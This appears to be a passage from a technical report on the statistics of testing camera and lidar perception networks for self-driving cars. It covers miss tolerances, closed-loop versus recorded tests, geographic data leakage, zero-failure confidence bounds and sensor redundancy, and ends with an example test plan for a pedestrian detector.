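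Kaul and colleagues translate errors into braking. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a phantom, they multiply its duration by the average braking it would have called for, which gives a loss of speed. These are their results for cars in nuScenes:

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
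| Missed cars that required braking of at least 4 m/s² | 696 | 764 | 919 |
| Phantom cars | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Speed lost to phantoms, total in m/s | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more speed loss in total. Counting false positives would have reversed this ranking. On Argoverse 2, though, CenterPoint had the higher total speed loss. All three pipelines used the same confidence threshold, which can trade off misses against phantoms differently in each, so the table doesn't show which is safest.

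The lost speed also doesn't predict how much a real car would slow down. The worst phantom had a value of 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, because the formula keeps adding up braking after a real car would have stopped. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their metrics to select errors to examine, but say the metrics can't replace closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car acts on what the network detects.

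### How many frames may the network miss?

A single missed frame seldom causes an accident, because the car gets another image a fraction of a second later. To find out how many it can afford to miss, start with the stopping distance for a stationary obstacle:

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay between the image and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. If the camera delivers a frame every T seconds and the pedestrian first becomes visible at distance R, the car can still stop after n missed frames, provided that

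n ≤ (R − stopping distance) / (v · T)

The table assumes a pedestrian first visible at 40 metres, a rate of ten frames per second, and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the value Kaul and colleagues use. On their scale, braking above 6 m/s² is an emergency.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Missed frames allowed | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Missed frames allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 38 | 11.2 m | 34 |
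| 50 km/h | 20.2 m | 14 | 28.3 m | 8 |
| 70 km/h | 37.3 m | 1 | 53.1 m | Too late even with none |

The number of acceptable missed frames therefore depends on the situation at least as much as on the network. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 22 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, only one missed frame is acceptable, even if the car brakes at 6 m/s².

Late outputs use up the same allowance. Suppose the tracker reports a new object only after three detections in a row, which adds 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 2.8 metres in that time, and the allowance at 40 metres falls from 14 frames to 12. In the example with the van, the car can no longer stop in time and hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h, although the network detected them in the first frame. Hoss therefore recommends that testers use the time an output became available, not the time of the image.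 Reporting slow computation separately from real misses also helps, since the remedies differ.

Recall per frame doesn't show how misses are distributed over time. Suppose each of 1,000 pedestrians is visible for 15 frames before the car must brake. One network misses 10% of the frames at random, so the chance that it misses a given pedestrian in all 15 is practically zero. A second network detects 900 of the pedestrians in every frame and the remaining 100 in none. Both have a recall of 90%, but the second would detect 100 pedestrians too late.

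Real networks fall between these extremes. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. But Abrecht and colleagues point out that an object may also appear and disappear in the output although the images barely change. They treat this as a form of brittleness and a burden for the tracker, and cite the 2022 study by Lyssenko and colleagues as an example of a test that evaluates it over consecutive outputs. A useful report would give the longest run of missed frames for each pedestrian, along with the longest run that was tolerable given the car's speed and its distance from them.

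### What recordings and closed-loop tests each miss

Most of the tests described so far are open-loop, meaning that outputs don't influence later inputs (*3D and 4D World Modeling*, 2025). Testers can therefore run many networks on the same real images, which is why *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concentrates on open-loop tests.

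A recording shows only what the camera saw along the path the recorded car took. If a network detects an object that isn't there and the car brakes, the car would then see the street from positions missing from the recording, and the driver behind might react. If the network detects a pedestrian late, the car would be closer to the pedestrian and moving faster in the next frame than the recorded car was. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that recordings can support a comparison of perception, but that a claim about closed-loop driving needs further evidence about how commands, motion and later observations affect each other.

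Some evidence on how much this matters comes from tests of whole driving networks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for methods that researchers had tested both on recordings and in CARLA. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not predict the closed-loop driving score. (The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven methods. The values in its table give about −0.14, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

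A combined score for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight methods. Progress alone reached 0.83, but avoiding collisions reached only 0.45. Collisions on recordings may still matter, because all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding them and so differed little. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, so it measures good driving in general more than safety.

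*iPad* (2025) found that, among 20 saved versions of one driving network, those that did better on collision metrics in recordings tended to get lower closed-loop scores. The paper suggests that this may be because recorded road users don't react to the tested car. For instance, if the tested car brakes gently, a recorded vehicle behind it may "hit" it when a real driver would also have slowed down.

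Closed-loop tests have other gaps. They usually need simulated images, whose realism is in question, and a model of how other people drive. Because they test the network together with one planner, a cautious planner can hide a weakness in perception. Scores also depend on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues report that the same method scored 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under another that treats slow driving more leniently. Results also vary between runs, but testers often do few runs because each one is expensive. For example, *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) evaluated each model on 913 scenes with one run per scene.

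It seems sensible to use recordings to measure how often and for how long a perception network misses people, and closed-loop tests to find out which of those misses lead to a collision. A closed-loop test without a collision is poor evidence about perception unless the tester also checks what the network detected during the drive.

### Networks that plan the path themselves

An end-to-end driving network maps sensor data directly to a path. Many also output boxes and lanes as intermediate results, which testers can score as they would those of a separate perception network. *DriveMamba* (2026) scores detected objects, lane maps, the predicted motion of other road users and the planned path.

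The main argument for such component tests is that they help explain failures. If the planned path runs through a pedestrian, a tester can check whether the network missed the person or detected them but planned badly. There is also evidence that better boxes lead to safer paths. Liao and colleagues changed how the end-to-end network SparseDrive learns to draw boxes, giving more weight to the parts of an object closest to the car. They report that its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

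The counterargument is that the boxes may be only a by-product. The path can depend on internal features that never become a box, so the network might avoid a pedestrian without drawing a box, or hit one despite drawing a perfect box. Good paths on recordings don't prove that the network perceives its surroundings well either. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple network reached top scores on nuScenes recordings using only the car's own speed and acceleration, without any images.

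The SparseDrive result weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the new training also changes the features that the planning part uses. The result doesn't show that a missed box leads to a dangerous path. Testers could examine this link directly by removing a pedestrian from an image and checking whether the planned path changes. Until someone establishes the link for a particular network, its box scores are better used for diagnosis than as a pass criterion.

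### From a requirement for the vehicle to one for the network

Regulators and the public care about how often the vehicle hits someone, but a developer needs a requirement for the network, such as a maximum miss rate at 40 metres. To derive that requirement from an acceptable collision rate, engineers must know how often a missed detection leads to a collision, and Hoss notes that this is typically unclear.

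Trackers and other sensors make it harder to work out which perception errors matter. A tracker can bridge a gap of a few frames, but it can't follow a pedestrian whom the network has never detected, and it can prolong a false detection. A second sensor helps only if it makes different errors. Suppose the camera network and the lidar network each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. If the lidar network also misses a fifth of the people whom the camera network misses, perhaps because a parked van hides them from both sensors, the figure is 0.2%, or 20 times as high. Whether a 1% miss rate is low enough can therefore depend on how often both networks miss the same person.

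Nobody has yet shown a reliable way to work out what to require of the network when other sensors and the tracker can hide its errors or share them. A team could record runs of consecutive frames in which the network misses an object, together with the other sensors' errors in the same scenes, and replay them in simulated drives with the real tracker and planner. Unlike Shin's proposal to delete single obstacles, this would reproduce gaps with realistic lengths and causes. The team could then measure the share of these runs that end in a collision, but the result would apply to only one version of the vehicle, and misses shared across sensors may be so rare that there are few to replay.

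## How much test data supports a claimed failure rate?

Suppose a car maker wants to claim that its perception network misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians at 40 metres, and the network detects every pedestrian in a test. The strength of this evidence depends on how many pedestrians the test included and how much their situations differed.

### No failures in n trials

Let p be the true miss rate, and let the test consist of n independent trials with one pedestrian each. The chance that the network misses nobody is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) if p is small. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives:

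n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same formula for fatal accidents. After n independent trials without a failure, a team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 failure-free trials. At 99.99% confidence, the factor rises from 3 to 9.2, so the team needs about 92,000.

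The 95% confidence level means that a network with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the network's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The team can also allow some misses, at the price of a longer test:

| Misses allowed | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Trials for a claim of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
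| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,100 |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with the first row and moves down after every miss, a bad network gets several chances to pass.

Good networks often fail a test that allows no misses. A network that misses 1 in 20,000 pedestrians, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) chooses sample sizes so that a sufficiently good system passes at least 80% of the time. To pass the no-miss test that often, a network would need a miss rate about one-thirteenth of the permitted rate.

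### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera that records ten frames per second delivers 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, as noted earlier, so most of them add little information. Survey statisticians correct for such groups of similar observations with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of frames per sequence, and ρ is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same sequence. If misses are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a network that missed someone in one frame also fails in another, randomly chosen frame of that sequence. With 100 frames per sequence and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. Supporting the claim of 1 in 10,000 then takes 30,000 × 50.5 frames, or about 1.5 million, from about 15,000 sequences.

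The formula is an approximation because it treats all pairs of frames in a sequence as equally correlated, although neighbouring frames are more alike, and assumes that sequences are independent of each other. For a test without failures, it gives roughly the largest number of frames a team could need at a given ρ. The true number is lower if many sequences contain just one or two misses, because the test is then more likely to include one. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of this kind, about 580,000 frames are enough at the same ρ.

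A team can't measure the correlation between misses if its test produces no misses. The cautious choice is to assume full correlation (ρ = 1), which treats each sequence as a single trial and raises the requirement to 30,000 sequences.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the 6,019 validation frames of the public nuScenes dataset come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. If a network made no errors on them, we could claim an error rate below 0.05% by counting each frame as an independent test, but only below 2% by counting each scene as one.

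The paper therefore calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap over scenes. It draws 150 scenes at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all evaluated frames of each, and does this 2,000 times to see how much the result varies. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) does the same with whole drives. But the method fails when a test has no errors, because every redrawn set also has none and the interval shrinks to zero.

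Wrongly assuming independence can also distort later steps in a safety argument. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception, assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. It then bounds the chance that the network misses at least 14 of up to 55 frames during an approach. If the network misses 10% of frames, that chance is 0.08% under independence. If all its misses fall on one pedestrian in ten, as in the earlier example of two networks with equal recall, the chance is 10%, more than 100 times as high.

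Gottschalk and colleagues suggest thinning the video by distance. They assume that frames less than one metre apart are probably highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. They call this assumption ad hoc, and it seems optimistic because a low sun or a dirty lens can affect a network for kilometres.

### From a hard test set back to the road

A deliberately hard test set exaggerates the failure rate, but a team can correct for this if it knows how common each slice is in real driving:

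overall rate = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of driving that belongs to slice i, and pᵢ is the network's failure rate in that slice. In an invented example, the network fails 40% of the time in a slice that makes up 2% of driving, and 1% of the time in the rest. The true overall failure rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.78%. A test set with equal numbers of samples from the slice and from the rest would give 20.5%, more than 11 times the true rate.

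The correction works only if the images in each slice are a random sample of that slice. If engineers chose the hard images because an earlier version of the network had failed on them, the 40% is probably too high, and reweighting the slices won't correct it.

Adding many hard cases also does little to make the overall rate more precise. With 500 hard and 500 ordinary images, all independent, the corrected rate is 1.78% with a margin of about 0.86 percentage points, compared with 0.82 points for a representative sample of 1,000 images. Nearly all the uncertainty in the half-and-half set comes from the ordinary images, because they represent 98% of driving and the set has only 500 of them. The best split would be about 90 hard and 910 ordinary images, which would reduce the margin to 0.66 points.

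A safety team may still want more hard images than that. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) proposes dividing the ODD into small areas and distributing tests among them according to risk. An area in which failures are likely to kill someone then gets more images than its effect on the average would justify.

The shares wᵢ are also estimates. Suppose the team found the hard condition in 20 of 1,000 independent stretches of driving. The estimated share is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. Even if the team knew both failure rates exactly, the overall rate could lie between 1.5% and 2.2%.

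*The missing link* deals with this by taking the share of crowded scenes from KITTI and using a 99% confidence interval. The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for KITTI's data coming from one region of Germany. The share may be very different in a city with busier pavements, and it also changes over time.

By the same 3/n rule, a condition that never appeared in the 1,000 stretches may still make up as much as 0.3% of driving. If the network always fails in that condition, the condition alone could raise the failure rate by 0.3 percentage points, 30 times the 1 in 10,000 the team wants to claim. Abrecht and colleagues warn about such "heavy tails", in which rare events remain too probable to neglect. They consider it very difficult to obtain even an approximately independent and representative sample of road images.

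### When the network has seen the test streets before

All these calculations assume that the test data are new to the network. If information from them has leaked into training, the measured failure rate is too low. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a check for near-copies using perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that are similar for images that look alike. This check would probably miss a second recording of the same street in different light.

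nuScenes and Argoverse 2 assign whole drives to the training, validation or test set to avoid near-copies across sets, but the cars drove the same streets many times. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that 85.5% of test samples in nuScenes and 41.9% in Argoverse 2 lie within five metres of a training sample. *StreamMapNet* (2023) measured the shared area instead and found that training data covered more than 85% of the validation locations in nuScenes and 54% in Argoverse 2.

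The effect is greatest for networks that draw a map of lanes and road edges from camera images. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* divided nuScenes and Argoverse 2 by place, so that training and test streets no longer overlapped. The mean average precision of MapTRv2, the best camera-based network on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on that dataset and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. A related network trained on the original division drew a road branch that was not visible in any of its images.

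Leakage can also mislead developers about what improves a network. The researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its precision rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on the geographic split, because the additional frames mostly helped the network memorize the streets in the training data.

Poh and colleagues examined NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a network plans the next four seconds from one moment of a recorded drive. In its original split into training and test scenes, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. The researchers trained each network once on this split and once on a geographic one, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen. The score, from 0 to 100, combines measures of collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

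| Network | Average score, original division | Average score, geographic division | Scenes with a score of zero, original | Scenes with a score of zero, geographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or lidar) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The averages fell only slightly, but the share of complete failures roughly doubled for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR. The two training sets also contain different mixtures of cities, which could explain part of the gap. Poh and colleagues therefore separated the test scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed the same spot. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points in the scenes where one had. In the other scenes it was 0.7 points, which is compatible with no gap.

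SparseDrive also detects objects, and its detection precision on nuScenes fell from 41.8 to 32.8 with a geographic division of the data. The two versions faced different test scenes, so some of the drop may have come from harder ones. The drop is still a reason to doubt that dividing the data by drive is enough for object detectors.

However, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), researchers at Bosch, concluded in *Driving on Memory* that memorised locations are unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance. They removed all Pittsburgh scenes from its training data and tested it in Pittsburgh on the second version of NAVSIM. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7.

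Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes, and both networks lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. Neither group has shown whether the results differ because of the networks or because the newer benchmark also uses reconstructed views away from the recorded path.

Löwens and colleagues also found a weakness that a geographic division can't fix. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives past the same place, so it had information about the street and its own speed but not about current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with camera images and 72.9 with neither images nor stored features. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that a network detects other road users. A test that scores pedestrian boxes directly is probably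 less vulnerable, because features stored from earlier drives can't show where pedestrians are now.

Whether the test data can come from the same streets as the training data depends on where the claimed failure rate is meant to apply. New recordings from the same streets are the right test for a shuttle that will only drive in one district, but a car that customers may drive anywhere in Europe has to be tested on data from places that are missing from the training data.

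### Using the same test set again

A team usually tests many versions of a network and keeps the best. Suppose 20 versions all have a true miss rate of 10%, and the team tests each on 1,000 independent pedestrians. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best one will show a miss rate of about 8.2% on average, just by luck. Versions of one network tend to fail on the same images, so the real effect is smaller, but the best version's measured miss rate will still be too low on average.

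The zero-failure test has the same problem. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes with a probability of 5%, but among 20 such networks with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team can allow each version only a 0.25% chance of passing at the limit. This raises the factor in the formula from 3 to 6, so the claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 60,000 trials instead of 30,000, which is a fairly modest increase for 20 attempts.

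That correction holds only if the team chooses the 20 versions in advance. If engineers look at the failures and collect training data to remove them, later results on the same test set no longer estimate performance on new data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* says that developers should not tune a network's settings on the test set. One solution is to give the final test set to a separate group that reports only whether the network passed, and to replace the set after a fixed number of attempts.

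### Can test driving alone prove that a vehicle is safe?

The 3/n rule requires a very large amount of test driving when the failure is a death. Gottschalk and colleagues use figures for German traffic in 2019, when 3,046 people died, or one for every 250 million kilometres driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars kill no more often than that, a company would need to drive them 750 million kilometres without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take about 17 years to cover that distance.

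They then estimate how many camera frames a direct test of the perception network would need:

| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between usable frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3 | 9.2 |
| Required improvement over human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the accepted risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
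| Frames | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

Labelling the frames in the lowest estimate would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that direct proof without assumptions is largely infeasible. They cite a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock that reached the same conclusion, finding that hundreds of millions to billions of test kilometres would be needed. Mühlenstädt and Bause call another version of the argument the "approval trap".

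Gottschalk and colleagues admit that several of the factors are guesses, but even without the last two, the lowest estimate is 75 billion frames. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of roughly 100, but the test would still be very large. A fleet can drive such distances after its release, but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk. It is also unclear how much of the old evidence still applies each time a network is retrained.

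The argument is about deaths per kilometre, so a test of 30,000 independent pedestrians is still possible, though expensive. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* takes advantage of this by separately estimating how often the perception system fails when it meets an obstacle and how many obstacles there are per kilometre.

Suppose the network must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 obstacles, and the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 kilometres. Together, these limits allow one miss per 100,000 kilometres. Testing this combined rate directly would require 300,000 kilometres without a miss. Testing the limits separately would require about 3,700 obstacles without a miss for the first (at 97.5% confidence, so that both claims together reach 95%) and at least a few hundred kilometres for the second. The paper describes the sample sizes in its own example as manageable.

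However, the saving depends on where the obstacles come from. A car that meets one obstacle per 100 kilometres would have to drive 370,000 kilometres to meet 3,700 of them. The team therefore has to stage obstacles or search for them in a large archive, and then show that they resemble those on the road.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling is a more general way to save data. The tester draws cases from a distribution q in which failures are frequent, then gives each failure a weight that restores the true distribution p:

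estimate = (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The term fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the network fails on case xᵢ and 0 otherwise. In the half-and-half test set, each failure in the hard slice gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each failure on an ordinary image gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. With 200 failures among 500 hard images and 5 among 500 ordinary ones, the estimate is (200 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96)/1,000, which is again 1.78%.

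The method saves the most trials when nearly all failures occur under one rare condition. Suppose that condition makes up 1 in 1,000 trials, and the network fails in 10% of them and never fails elsewhere. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. Measuring that rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about a million representative trials, but only 900 trials sampled from the rare condition.

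The weak point is the assumption that the network never fails elsewhere. To show that the other 99.9% of driving adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate, the team again needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed to measure a known weakness, but not the number needed to show that no unknown one exists.

It also requires the ratio p/q, which testers can calculate for broad slices or simulator settings but not for individual photographs. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses models of perception errors instead of images. This makes sampling easier, but the result then depends on the accuracy of the error model.

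### Counting earlier evidence

A team usually has results from earlier versions, simulation and component tests, and Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with a new test. Suppose the team is 90% sure that the network fails once in 100,000 trials and sees a 10% chance that it fails once in 5,000. After 10,000 independent trials without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to 1.6%. The team reaches this strong conclusion with a third of the trials that the 3/n rule requires.

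If those 10,000 trials were frames with a design effect of 50.5, they would be equivalent to about 200 independent trials, and the probability of the bad case would fall only to 9.7%. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) study this problem for the protection system of a nuclear power plant and show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and obtain a cautious limit. They warn that leaving out these doubts can make the result "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests.

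*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a system with no test failures can sometimes warrant less confidence than one that has failed. This makes sense if a long run without failures suggests that the tests were all alike. The paper also finds cases where doubts about the tests' independence make little or no difference.

The prior is the most disputable part of the calculation. Basing a 90% prior on an earlier network means assuming that retraining has not introduced new weaknesses. With a 50% prior, the bad case would still have a probability of 13% after the same 10,000 independent trials.

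### Two sensors with partly independent errors

If a camera network and a lidar network each miss 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million cases. Testing that rate directly would take 300 million trials, while testing the networks separately would take about 37,000 each. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, for their lowest estimate, two independent systems would reduce the test from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million.

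Most of this saving disappears if the errors are even slightly correlated. For two networks with the same small miss rate p, the chance that both fail is:

p(both) ≈ ρ · p + p²

Here, ρ is the correlation between the two networks' errors. At ρ = 0.01, both networks miss the same person about once in a million cases, 100 times as often as if their errors were independent. The number of frames rises from 52 million to 37 billion.

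*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that some pairs of sensors have "completely non-correlated errors". Radar works in bad weather, but metal objects can cause it to make errors. A camera handles metal objects well but works less well in bad weather. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often the sensors fail together.

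*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently when, for example, the sun blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected. The assumption can be wrong for other faults, including software delays that corrupt data before the system combines them, and bad weather that coincides with a worn or displaced sensor. Independence also depends on how engineers combine the sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a system that merges camera, radar and lidar into a single channel has redundancy but no independence. If that channel relies on all three, mud on the camera lens can disturb the whole result.

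Gottschalk and colleagues found error correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of networks that classified the same handwritten letters or small photographs. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation noticeably, but using a different architecture hardly changed it. When five networks classified a three-dimensional digit from different angles, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. These are toy problems without real sensors, so the values don't carry over to cars, but they show that we can't assume separately trained networks make independent errors.

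Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low correlation between two sensors' failures takes about as many trials as testing the combined system directly, which redundancy was meant to avoid. This is because a team can't learn how rarely both sensors fail together without observing a very large number of cases with both running.

### What counts as one trial?

Every number above depends on the unit that the team counts. The nuScenes validation set shows how much the choice matters when a network makes no errors:

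| Unit | Number of units | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 6,019 | 0.05% |
| Scene of about 20 seconds | 150 | 2% |
| City | 2 | 78% |

Researchers have not agreed on a defensible unit for counting perception failures. One candidate is the encounter, which begins when a pedestrian becomes visible and ends when the car can no longer stop in time. The network fails if it misses the pedestrian for too many frames in a row. Encounters reflect the danger better than single frames do. In simulated car-following tests, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the share of frames in which the vehicle ahead was detected above about 75% did not prevent any more collisions, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect.

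Counting encounters instead of frames removes the dependence between frames, but encounters with two pedestrians on the same dark street are still not independent. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) obtains nearly independent values by averaging over intervals or by repeating a run with a new random arrangement of objects. The second option is easy in a simulator but impossible in a real city.

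The right unit for counting trials probably depends on why the network fails. 500 pedestrians on one drive may come close to 500 trials if the network overlooks people in dark coats, but may amount to a single trial if it fails when the sun is low, because all 500 share the same light. A team that doesn't yet know its network's weaknesses can't tell which case applies, so it should at least report its limit on the failure rate separately for encounters, drives and places.

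Testers could also estimate the correlation between errors from milder ones, such as low-confidence detections of pedestrians. These are common enough to show whether they cluster by street, day or vehicle. The estimate would be useful only if complete misses cluster in the same way, which is hard to check when a network has very few of them.

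## How do several test sets combine into a safety argument?

A low failure rate is not enough for a safety case, the argument that a system is acceptably safe. If wheelchair users make up only 1 in 5,000 of the people the car has to brake for, a detector could miss all of them and still meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, as long as it detects everyone else.

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that the car will very rarely hit someone because its detector missed them. Engineers split this into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, and they write down the assumptions. Willers and colleagues describe an approach that treats each narrower claim as a contract, which guarantees a certain performance from the network if stated conditions hold. For example, a contract might guarantee that the network detects a pedestrian within half a second if at least half of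 the person is visible and the lens is clean. The safety case then also needs evidence that the car can detect a dirty lens.

Gauerhof points out that scoring best in a comparison is not evidence of safety, because the best method may still not be good enough. A network with a lower average score can be safe if it meets its safety requirements.

### The eight test sets in the Bosch survey

The 2021 survey that Gauerhof reprints proposes eight test sets:

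| Test set | Inputs | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set | Ordinary held-out data | Average performance |
| Invariance in the domain | Synthetic images that cover a domain model | Equal performance under known variations |
| Network corner cases | Recordings chosen because they are informative | Behaviour in rare cases |
| System corner cases | Closed-loop simulation | The network's part in dangerous driving |
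| Vision hazards | Recordings with marked hazards, as in WildDash | Worst-case behaviour |
| Input perturbations | Altered recordings | Robustness |
| Controlled shift | Recordings from, for example, another camera | Robustness to a small change of data source |
| Consistency over time | Sequences from test drives | Stable outputs from frame to frame |

The group assigned these sets to four of the nine safety concerns on the 2020 list: incomprehensible behaviour, unknown behaviour in rare critical cases, unreliable confidence, and brittleness. They call the assignment an example and say it depends on the network's task and the rest of the vehicle.

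The survey also requires a network to pass every test set separately. A high average score can't make up for brittleness, for instance. The survey leaves the pass limits to the developer.

### A test setup for one pedestrian detector

This example applies these ideas to a camera-based pedestrian detector for a car that drives in one city at up to 50 km/h. The unit of counting is the encounter, a situation in which the car would hit a pedestrian if it didn't brake. The detector fails an encounter if it misses the pedestrian in so many consecutive frames that the car can no longer stop in time. The encounters in each set involve different people, streets and days, so they are nearly independent.

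| Test set | Purpose | Metric | Pass rule | Safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample: 6,300 encounters from ordinary driving | Estimate the failure rate on the road | Failed encounters | At most 2 | Safety-agnostic evaluation |
| Coverage set: 21 combinations of conditions, 60 encounters each | Find weaknesses in conditions that experts can name | Failure rate for each pair of conditions | All permitted pairs present, each below 5% | Insufficient coverage of the ODD; data biases |
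| Rare-case set: 630 encounters for each case, such as wheelchair users or low sun | Test people and conditions that the sample hardly contains | Failed encounters for each case | At most 2 per case | Unknown predictions in rare cases; data biases |
| Robustness set: altered recordings, plus recordings from a second camera | Measure the effect of weather, noise and camera changes | Recall and calibration error at each severity | Recall drops by at most 1 point while people can still see the pedestrian; beyond that, confidence must fall too | Brittleness; uncertainty quantification; domain mismatch |
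| Simulated series: closed-loop drives | Test situations too dangerous to stage | Collisions | No collision that the car avoids when it receives perfect perception data | Unknown predictions in rare cases; safety-agnostic evaluation |
| Regression set: past failures, plus new recordings of the same conditions | Check that corrected weaknesses don't return | Repeated failures | None | Shift over time; unknown predictions in rare cases |

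Most of these elements come from the survey. The representative sample corresponds to its standard set, and the rare-case set combines its network corner cases with its vision hazards. The robustness set combines input perturbations with the controlled shift. Counting missed frames within an encounter covers part of what the survey calls consistency over time. The coverage set uses a domain model, as the survey's second set does, but contains recordings instead of synthetic images.

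This report adds the regression set, the encounter metric, the sizes, the pass rules and the assignment to the 2024 list of concerns. The survey mentions regression testing only in passing. The numbers are illustrative, and no standard prescribes them.

The sample size of 6,300 encounters comes from the confidence bounds explained earlier. If the detector fails at most twice, the team can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A detector that fails in 1 in 5,000 encounters passes this test 87% of the time. A test with 3,000 encounters and no failures allowed would support the same claim, but this detector would pass it only 55% of the time. If a car has one such encounter per hour, the larger test takes 6,300 hours of driving, or about a month for 20 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

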